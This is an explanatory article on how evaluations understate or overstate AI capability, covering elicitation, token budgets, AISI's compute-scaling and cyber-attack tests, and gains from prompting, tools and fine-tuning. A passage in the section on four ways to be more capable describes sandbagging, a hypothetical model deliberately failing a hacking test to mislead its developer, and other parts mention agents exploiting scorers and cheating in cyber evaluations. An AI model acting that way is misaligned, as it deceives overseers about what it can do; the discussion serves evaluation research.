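# Whether AI systems are more capable than publicly known, and how to judge hidden capability from research results

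## What a test result shows about what a model can do

Developers and independent researchers test AI systems on tasks and publish the scores. Companies use the scores to decide whether a system is safe to release, governments consult them when writing rules, and others use them to judge the field's progress. But each score records only what one system did in one test. The same system might do better with more time, better tools or further training, and a developer might have a stronger system that outsiders cannot use. Hidden capability is the difference between what existing systems can do and what the public record shows.

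### Basic terms

Most of these systems are large language models. Such a model is a very large collection of numbers, set by training on text and other data, that a computer uses to answer a question, continue a text or choose the next action. The model reads and writes tokens, which are word fragments. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use exam questions, while others have the model repair software and run automatic checks on the result. For tasks with many steps, a model needs a harness (often called a scaffold), which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model running in a harness is an agent. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. The test setup is everything about a test except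 the model and the tasks: the prompt, the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, the feedback and the scoring.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a common summary measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% version, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes, so o3 should finish about half of the tasks that take an expert that long. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs. METR (2026) put the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work.

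The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher numbers. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Both measures have the limits of the tests they are based on.

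### Capability as the best score within a budget

Capability, as used here, is the best score a model reaches on a set of tasks under any test setup that fits a stated budget. Write score(e) for the model's average score under setup e, and B for the budget. Then

C(B) = the maximum of score(e), over all setups e that cost no more than B.

C(B) is the highest score a model can reach using any setup within budget B. An evaluator's setup within that budget is one of these, so its score cannot exceed C(B) and is a lower bound on the model's capability. The bound can fail if a small sample comes out high by chance, the model cheats by finding the answer instead of doing the work, or a faulty scorer passes wrong answers.

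Raising the budget can never lower C(B), because every cheaper setup remains available. Longer runs sometimes make a model do worse, but a user who notices this can stop earlier. Another reason the definition must include the budget is that, with unlimited money for fine-tuning, someone could teach a weak model almost anything, and the definition would no longer describe the model itself.

Evaluators can't try every setup, so they approach a model's maximum performance through elicitation, the work of getting the model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some of the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, an agent harness, and several copies of the model criticising one another. The elicitation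 gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score under the best known elicitation. The best known elicitation may not reach the model's true maximum, so a measured gap can be too small.

A test result can be a valid lower bound on what a model can do and still be far below its actual capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory bugs. With a new harness, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% result was therefore too low by a factor of 14 or more.

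*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, rather than as the maximum, so one good run or one isolated error has little effect. That is probably the better definition for a firm deciding whether to rely on a model every day. The maximum suits the question of hidden capability, which is what somebody could get out of a model if they tried. Under that definition, one lucky success in a hundred runs produces a high score only if the setup allows a hundred attempts and has some way to pick out the right one.

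### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

Suppose someone photographs forty crumpled shop receipts and asks a model for the total. The model answers £1,283.47, and a bookkeeper who adds up the receipts separately gets the same figure. The model could not plausibly have guessed that number. As long as the total was not written in the photographs, the result shows that this model, in this setup, can add up these receipts.

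Suppose the model's total doesn't match the bookkeeper's. The model may be unable to do the job. Or it may have been given two blurred photographs, had no calculator, run out of tokens at the thirtieth receipt, or left out the sales tax because the request did not mention it. The bookkeeper may also have made the mistake. Only the first explanation concerns what the model can do, and to establish it, someone would have to rule out every other explanation, including those they had not thought of.

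The writer Gwern (2020) said of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. This was one user's experience with a model that was unusually sensitive to wording. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that a completed task shows conclusively that a model has an ability, while a failed one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out the best a model can do. METR (2024) had noted earlier that once a model is in wide use, many people try many approaches, and it is hard to put a ceiling on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

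There are more possible innocent explanations when an agent fails a test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that hit a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a brittle on-screen control during tasks they are fundamentally able to finish. Tight limits on tokens and submissions can also lower a score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a test with few tokens and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

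A success with forty receipts does not show that the model could manage four hundred, or handwritten ones. Kapoor and colleagues also note that one success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on a typical attempt. If many well-funded attempts of different kinds all fail, inability becomes the more likely explanation, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how likely a success would be in the same setup. But those failures do not rule out success in a setup that nobody tried. Failures are even weaker evidence of inability if the model is not trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests cannot set any upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, since a capable model can behave exactly like one without the ability.

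### Four ways to be more capable than publicly known

People who say AI is more capable than publicly known can mean quite different things, and who is unaware of the capability also varies.

People who say AI systems are more capable than publicly known may mean that a model anyone can use would do better under a stronger test setup than the published ones. In that case, the developer may know no more than the public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a company's own evaluation as a lower bound because an outsider with a better harness, more computing power or a different hunch about the model's strengths can exceed it. A forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of failing to bring out their models' full abilities in tests, and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how far the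 results fall short. If that is right, a skilled user could know things about a model that neither its developer nor the research literature has recorded.

A different claim is that a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a hypothetical model that recognises a test of hacking skill and does badly so that its developer settles for weak security. The developer is then deceived along with everyone else. METR also considered a case in which external evaluators worry that a person has tweaked the model to fail the specific test tasks while it keeps most of its underlying ability. In that case, the developer may well know, and only the outside evaluators are misled.

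The third meaning is that the research literature tests older or weaker models than the ones on sale, which can happen without any secrecy. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers and found that the median paper tested a model well below the best one publicly available at the time. Their composite example is a clinical study that tests a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode off and no tools, then reports in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. That abstract would misinform a doctor about current systems, but not the developer or anyone who pays for the newer model and tries it. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a result reported without its setup is a claim about one testing configuration, but they do not claim that the best model would succeed if the study were rerun.

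Finally, a developer may have a stronger model and not release it. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* on a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release the model, and that the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to its Mythos model. In November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed a stronger claim from an Axios investigation, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. This claim rests on staff testimony rather than measurement. In replies reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the companies discussed safety requirements and possible delays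 but did not say how large the gap is. The public and outside researchers therefore lack information about these models that the developers have. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, complains that results from tests of prerelease models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that run them.

These gaps can add up. A company may fail to elicit the full capability of a model it is withholding, and a paper may test last year's model on a tiny budget. More work by outsiders would help with both of the paper's problems, but outsiders cannot test a model that the company does not let them run.

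### The argument that published results understate capability

The case for hidden capability in public models has three premises:

1. A model's score depends on the test setup as well as on the model.
2. Most studies use cheaper setups than a determined user could afford.
3. Better-resourced setups score higher.

Therefore, published results understate capability.

A case like GPT-4 Turbo's makes the first premise hard to dispute, and McFadyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

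*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from staff at METR, discusses WeirdML, a set of 19 machine-learning challenges. Each would probably take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars of labour, while the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The post proposes counting a model's labour as "adequate" if the model can keep spending until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a human would on the same task.

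Cost is a decent excuse for evaluators who fall short of this. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. A user with one problem to solve pays for one run, but an evaluator who tests ten models on 100 tasks, five times each, pays for 5,000 runs, or about $50,000 at the same average. Still, the premise is about "most" evaluations, and nobody in this debate seems to have counted them. McFadyen and colleagues say only that "many" evaluations use modest budgets and a single submission.

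The third premise is generally true, but it has exceptions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports large gains from bigger budgets in several fields, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More computing appears to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and to help little when feedback is weak. So the conclusion should cover many published results, but not all.

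The argument's conclusion also follows partly from its definition of capability. If capability means the best score a model can get within a given budget, an honest score can only equal it or fall below it. The premises matter because they give reason to think that the shortfall is common and sometimes large. Experiments have to measure how large it is.

### The rival claim

Critics argue that published results overstate what models can do. A forum essay, *Against credulous AI hype*, argues that readers should treat a company's account of its new model as advertising. It adds that benchmark answers leak into training data, that training tasks often resemble the test, and that some agents can get full marks by exploiting the scorer. Its main example is Anthropic's report that Mythos turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time. According to the essay, the target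 was an imitation of Firefox without critical defences, nearly every success relied on two bugs that the browser no longer has, and the rate of full success without those two bugs was 4.4%. The 72% may be a sound lower bound for the task Anthropic set, but it does not measure the success rate against the real browser.

One commenter on the essay replied that companies hoping to impress customers do not usually publish long documents about their product's dangers and their own mistakes, and that confident claims about the fundamental limits of language models have often been wrong so far. This is a fair reply to the charge of advertising, but it does not address leaked answers or faulty scoring, which would inflate a score however honest the company was.

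Kapoor and colleagues think that benchmarks both overstate capability, because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to score automatically, and understate it, because budgets are small and incidental obstacles stop agents that could have finished. Both errors can affect the same score. A score of 60% might include 15 points that came from leaked answers and lack 15 points that a larger budget would have added. The errors would then cancel out, and the total would look accurate.

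## How larger compute budgets change test results

The token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may use, is the easiest part of a test setup to change. An evaluator who records the token count at which each success occurs can plot the score against the budget to get a capability curve. On a plateau, the curve is flat and more tokens don't raise the score. If a test stops while the curve is still rising, its score depends partly on where the evaluator chose to stop.

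### One long attempt or many separate ones

Testers can use extra tokens for one long attempt (serial compute) or for many attempts that each start from scratch (parallel compute). A long attempt gives a model time to explore, check its work and undo mistakes. Separate attempts help when a model only sometimes starts with the right approach.

The length of an attempt is limited by the model's context window, the number of tokens it can read at once. Context compaction gets around this limit by having the model summarize the earlier part of a run when the record grows too long. The harness replaces that part with the summary, and the work continues from there. Evaluators can also allow resubmission, where a model submits an answer, reasons further and submits another within the same run.

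For separate attempts there is a simple formula. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To use that success, someone must be able to recognise which attempt worked.

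The p in this formula is the chance of solving a single task in one attempt, so using a benchmark's average score for p is a mistake. If a model has a 10% chance on each of half the tasks in a benchmark and no chance on the rest, its average score is 5%. Its pass@20 is 44%, not the 64% the formula gives when p is 5%, and no number of attempts will raise it above 50%. Researchers therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

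A mixture of tasks can also make a curve misleading. If a curve flattens after a few million tokens, the runs may have stopped making progress, or the easy tasks may have been solved early while the rest were too hard from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about time-horizon curves. Several analysts had concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but their data compared different tasks, so they couldn't separate that pattern from differences in difficulty. Repeated runs on the same task make it possible to separate the two.

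### AISI's June 2026 experiment

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions, using the same plain harness with compaction. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, called oracle feedback, it was told whether each answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A run could include up to 999 submissions, but a second model stopped it after three equivalent answers in a row.

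The researchers added existing AISI data from two cyber tests, which also had five runs per task but used only oracle feedback. The data cover ten models on one test and five on the other, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain from usual budget to cap | Curve at the cap |
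|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 points | Rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 points | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 points | Flat for the oldest models, mostly rising for newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 points | Flat for most models |
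| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 points | Flat for all six, within the usual budget |
| Cyber capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | – | 50M | – | Rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1, with 32 steps | – | 100M | – | Rising for three of five models |

The gains are averages across models in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are points on the benchmark's own scale. Where published budgets varied, the researchers measured the gain from the highest budget in the range.

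That choice makes TerminalBench look flatter than it is. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If the curve kept the same slope, a full tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far short of FrontierMath's 12. The same arithmetic gives about 6 points for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. So the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, look alike in the table but probably differ a good deal in how much a larger compute budget would raise scores.

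AISI's later blog post on the work reports gains of "~25%" on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens, and "~22%" on Humanity's Last Exam. It does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. A model that starts at 50% would reach 75% with a gain of 25 points, but only about 63% with a relative gain of 25%. The software figure is larger than those in the table mainly because it is measured from a much smaller budget.

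HealthBench is the clear example of scores levelling off as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that its questions may depend on knowledge the model either has or lacks, that the automatic grader may no longer distinguish between good answers, or that the harness may have been unsuited to the task. The plateau therefore shows that using more tokens in this way didn't help, but using them differently might.

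The direction of the FrontierMath result is plausible, but its size deserves little weight. The gain of 11.7 points on 12 tasks is about one and a half tasks, with a spread of ±11.0 points. The problems also come from the benchmark's public set, so some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

Resubmission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Between the first submission and the best level reached later, scores rose by 17.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a little over 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 10.4 on TerminalBench, and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions, after which most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating itself. A few short answers use very few tokens, so HealthBench scores can improve with resubmission even though the benchmark's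 curve is flat.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a solution. The gain was about 6 points on TerminalBench and under 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, presumably because an agent that has to read and repair a large program makes little progress in a run with few tokens. On FrontierMath, the three newest models solved fewer tasks in ten short runs than in one long run.

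### When starting again beats carrying on

Restarts become attractive again with much larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session to work on 14 problems with no known best answer, such as making a piece of code run faster. Each problem has a numerical score, so the researchers could track how the best solution improved during a session.

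The baseline was an agent that repeatedly starts afresh and keeps its best result. Suppose two batches contain n and m such attempts, all drawn from the same distribution of scores. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the best one falls in the first batch with probability n/(n + m). A batch ten times larger therefore wins with odds of 10 to 1, which equals a 400-point difference on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. If an agent in one long session gains less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, it would have done better to start again.

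Several agents beat this rate early on. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it when the researchers pooled the problems, although their solutions were still improving. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. A test with a very large budget can therefore still understate what a model can do if the evaluator uses the whole budget on one run.

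On a programming contest problem, the agents levelled off within their runs of up to three days, while the ten strongest human contestants kept improving and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people learn about a problem as they work on it in a way that the agents don't. This is one contest, but it suggests that some of the gap between agents and experts comes from a limit in the agents that a larger budget wouldn't remove.

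### The cyber results

The evidence that very large budgets improve results is strongest in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests on private hacking tasks by AISI, which allowed 50 million tokens, and the security company Irregular, which allowed 1,000 turns. Both limits were far looser than usual. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. At AISI, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. At that rate, going from 50 million tokens to 100 million would add about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but would take 50 times as many additional tokens.

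About 8% of the tasks, or roughly six in a suite of 70 or 80, took more than 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The 8% is a share of tasks, not a rise in the average success rate. AISI warned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

The effect looks larger on a time-horizon scale. AISI's estimate of frontier models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from fitted curves rather than counts of completed 14-hour tasks.

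A larger budget also makes progress appear faster. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget, against 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Those ranges imply a difference nearer 70% or 80%, so the size of the effect is only approximate.

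The Last Ones, the longest of these tests, is a simulated company network in which an agent must carry out a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In one round of AISI tests with up to 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank those two with confidence. Because Mythos Preview itself changed between rounds, its improvement may not be due to compute alone.

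AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covered seven models released up to February 2026 and reported no plateau in performance as compute budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues found that two models did plateau on one test, The Last Ones. They think Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they ran on it, levelled off because it was stuck, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it had completed most of the steps.

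AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the late successes in these results may have come from a shortcut rather than the intended attack.

### Why a cap hits long tasks and new models hardest

AISI compared how long a task takes a human with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. An agent has to read the files, run the commands and look at the results, and a task with more of these steps takes more tokens however skilled the agent is.

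It is less clear how fast token use grows with the time a task takes a human. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. If the exponent describes how tokens grow with human time, a one-hour task should need at most sixty times the tokens of a one-minute task, but the examples imply about a thousand times. Either the exponent describes human time as a function of tokens, or the examples are very loose. In either case, a fixed token cap runs out on the longest tasks first.

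A low token cap can distort a trend by hiding most of a newer model's progress. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent needs at least 1 million tokens for every hour of human work. An older model can handle tasks of up to 1 hour, and a newer one tasks of up to 14 hours. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the older model appears to manage 1 hour and the newer one 2.5 hours. Under a cap of 50 million, the older model still manages 1 hour, but the newer one manages 14.

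Newer models also seem to make better use of long runs. AISI noted in its March study that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches. If a model has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake in each million tokens, only 11% of its runs will have avoided one after 10 million tokens, so a budget of 50 million would be mostly wasted. With a 2% chance, 82% of runs will have avoided one after 10 million tokens and 36% after 50 million.

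McFadyen and colleagues split the newer models' improvement into three parts: whether a model could solve a task in at least two runs, how often it solved such tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all five main benchmarks and on the capture-the-flag tasks. They solved them more reliably on all of these except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six. So the newer models improved mostly by getting further with a large budget, and less by needing fewer tokens.

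Newer models clearly gain more from extra compute on only some benchmarks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, once models had begun to solve tasks, newer models' scores rose clearly faster with compute. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the link between this rate of improvement and release date was weak or absent. The comparison covers only six models on each of the main benchmarks. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

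### What happens without an answer key

All these curves depend on somebody being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and in real work often nobody can. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, and a programmer can run tests, but a doctor with twenty different diagnoses from the same model has no similar way to check which is right.

Oracle feedback made a large difference on one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points, and on the other three benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. The gains without feedback may not carry over to users who have none, because a run earned credit if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model didn't know which one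 was.

When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

An imperfect checker also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose the earlier model, with its 5% chance of a right answer per try, is paired with a checker that passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the user accepts the first answer that passes. After up to twenty tries, the user has a right answer 45% of the time, a wrong one 42% of the time and none 13% of the time. A perfect checker would raise the chance of a right answer to the 64% given by the formula. With the imperfect checker, even unlimited tries raise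 it to only 51%.

The same problem may affect one of the larger gains above. An automatic grader marks HealthBench, and McFadyen and colleagues found that its marks were noisy, with errors about equally likely in either direction. They argue that such errors cancel out on average. But pass@10 keeps the best of ten results, which tends to be one that the grader marked too high, so the rise from 50% to 78% is probably somewhat inflated. The worry is much smaller for Humanity's Last Exam, because the grader wrongly passed only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check against two stronger models.

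Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, a task with a 5% success rate costs about $200 per success. That is a trivial expense for a criminal group pursuing a valuable target, but far too much for a student to spend on a homework question. Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the budget per run grows, because small budgets produce almost no successes, while with very large ones money is spent continuing runs that went wrong much earlier.

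Readers often can't tell where a published score lies on the curve of score against compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of scores and test rules for their seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions a run allowed.

### The best answer from several models

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and asked how well an ideal selector could do by picking the best of all those answers. In the subtitle of their paper, *The Capability Frontier*, they claim that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance.

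In the mildest version, the selector is given each model's probability of answering each question correctly, and sends the question to the model with the highest. This cuts the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. In the next version, every model answers once and a perfect judge picks a correct answer if there is one, which cuts errors by 66%. With ten answers from every model, or about 210 per question, errors fall by 82%.

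All three percentages are relative reductions in error, and they sound larger than the changes in score. The average score rises from 82.4% to 88.8% in the mildest version, to 91.7% in the next and to 95.2% in the last. The full gain of about 13 percentage points cuts the average error from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of about 73%. The 82% figure is higher because it averages the reductions on each benchmark. A coding test where the score rose from 97.4% to 100%, for example, counts as a 100% reduction and pulls the average up.

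Fowler and colleagues matched the cost of the best single model for the 54% reduction, but not for the 82% reduction. They report that the last version raises the average cost per question from 17 cents to $9.34, about 55 times as much, even assuming that the judge is free and makes no errors. They acknowledge both assumptions and expect cleverer methods to achieve similar gains for less.

Another error arises when a researcher runs each model a few times and picks the one with the best average, because some of the winners will have won by luck. Fowler and colleagues correct the 54% figure for this, but they used only ten runs per question, and their simplest correction requires about 50.

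It is harder to say whose capability the 82% measures. Suppose model A can answer only the odd-numbered questions in an exam and model B only the even-numbered ones. Neither can score above 50% alone, however much compute it uses, but the pair scores 100% if a selector always picks the correct answer from the two. That 100% measures the combined capability of both models and the selector, and building such a selector may be as hard as answering the exam questions.

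The combined score of several models is the right measure of what the public could do with all available AI, provided that the user can check the answers. Someone who wants to write malware or prove a theorem can pay for several models and doesn't care which one supplies the answer. But the combined score doesn't show whether a company's own model is safe to release, or how far a published score understates the model named beside it.

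The selector's help is easy to see on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the combined score reaches 100%. But with a perfect selector, someone who guessed at random would have a 94% chance of being right within ten tries. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. The rise from 40.8% to 74.2% on Terminal-Bench is much more informative, because guessing is hardly possible there. However, Fowler and colleagues compare about 210 attempts by a group of models with the average single attempt by the best one. Measuring how much better that model could do with more compute would require giving it the extra attempts as well.

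## How prompts, tools and extra training change test results

A larger token budget lets a model work for longer in the same way. Evaluators can also change how it works by adding examples to the prompt, giving it tools, improving the harness or training it further. These changes fix different kinds of failure, and some require almost no resources.

### What each method does

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts a few solved examples before the question, and the model infers from them what kind of answer to give. This fixes failures in which the model had the knowledge but misread the task or answered in the wrong format. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This helps with multi-step problems because the model can build on what it has already written. Neither method involves training, but both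 use more tokens per question.

Tools make up for a language model's weak skills and missing information. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, and a search engine supplies facts missing from the training data. Adding tools mostly requires software work, plus sometimes a little fine-tuning so that the model learns when to use each one.

A harness does more than provide tools. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines one as three procedures, C, U and T. If s is the current state of the work (the history, files, plan and remaining budget), each step runs as follows:

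context = C(s), action = the model's response to that context, (observation, new s) = U(s, action).

The harness, the software that runs a model during a test, can make a capable model fail. It may leave out a fact the model needs or reject a sensible command over its formatting. It also decides after each step whether to stop, and may end the run too early. A better harness removes these failures, and building one mostly takes engineering time.

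Fine-tuning changes the model itself. One method trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. People or a stronger model must produce these, which takes labour. Another method, reinforcement learning, has the model make its own attempts and makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more likely. This requires some way to score an attempt. Both methods can fix bad habits, such as giving up early or ignoring part of a request, and with enough data they can also teach new skills.

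When a model is trained with rewards, some of what it learns may be specific to the harness it was trained in. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models trained in a single harness with models trained in many, then tested both in a harness that neither group had used. The models trained in many harnesses scored 4 to 5 points higher on average across three benchmarks.

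### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may be very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into training compute. Suppose developers train a model with compute C and then improve it by one of these methods. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Then

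compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

The first case is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, against about 3.1 × 10^23 for OpenAI's GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Its gain on those tests was therefore more than about 20 (3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22). The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement despite having a translator as one of its tools, so the gain there was about 1.

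Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and many were above 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple of usual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | about 10 |
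| Toolformer | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible next steps | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
| Picking from 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | none to over 3,900 | 0.3% | 1 |

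The largest gain in the table, 3,900, comes from human judges' preferences between answers, which InstructGPT's training optimised. The same training brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other papers' results, and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models.

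### GPT-4o on the first ARC benchmark

In a well-known 2024 demonstration, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used OpenAI's GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checked each one automatically against the solved examples.

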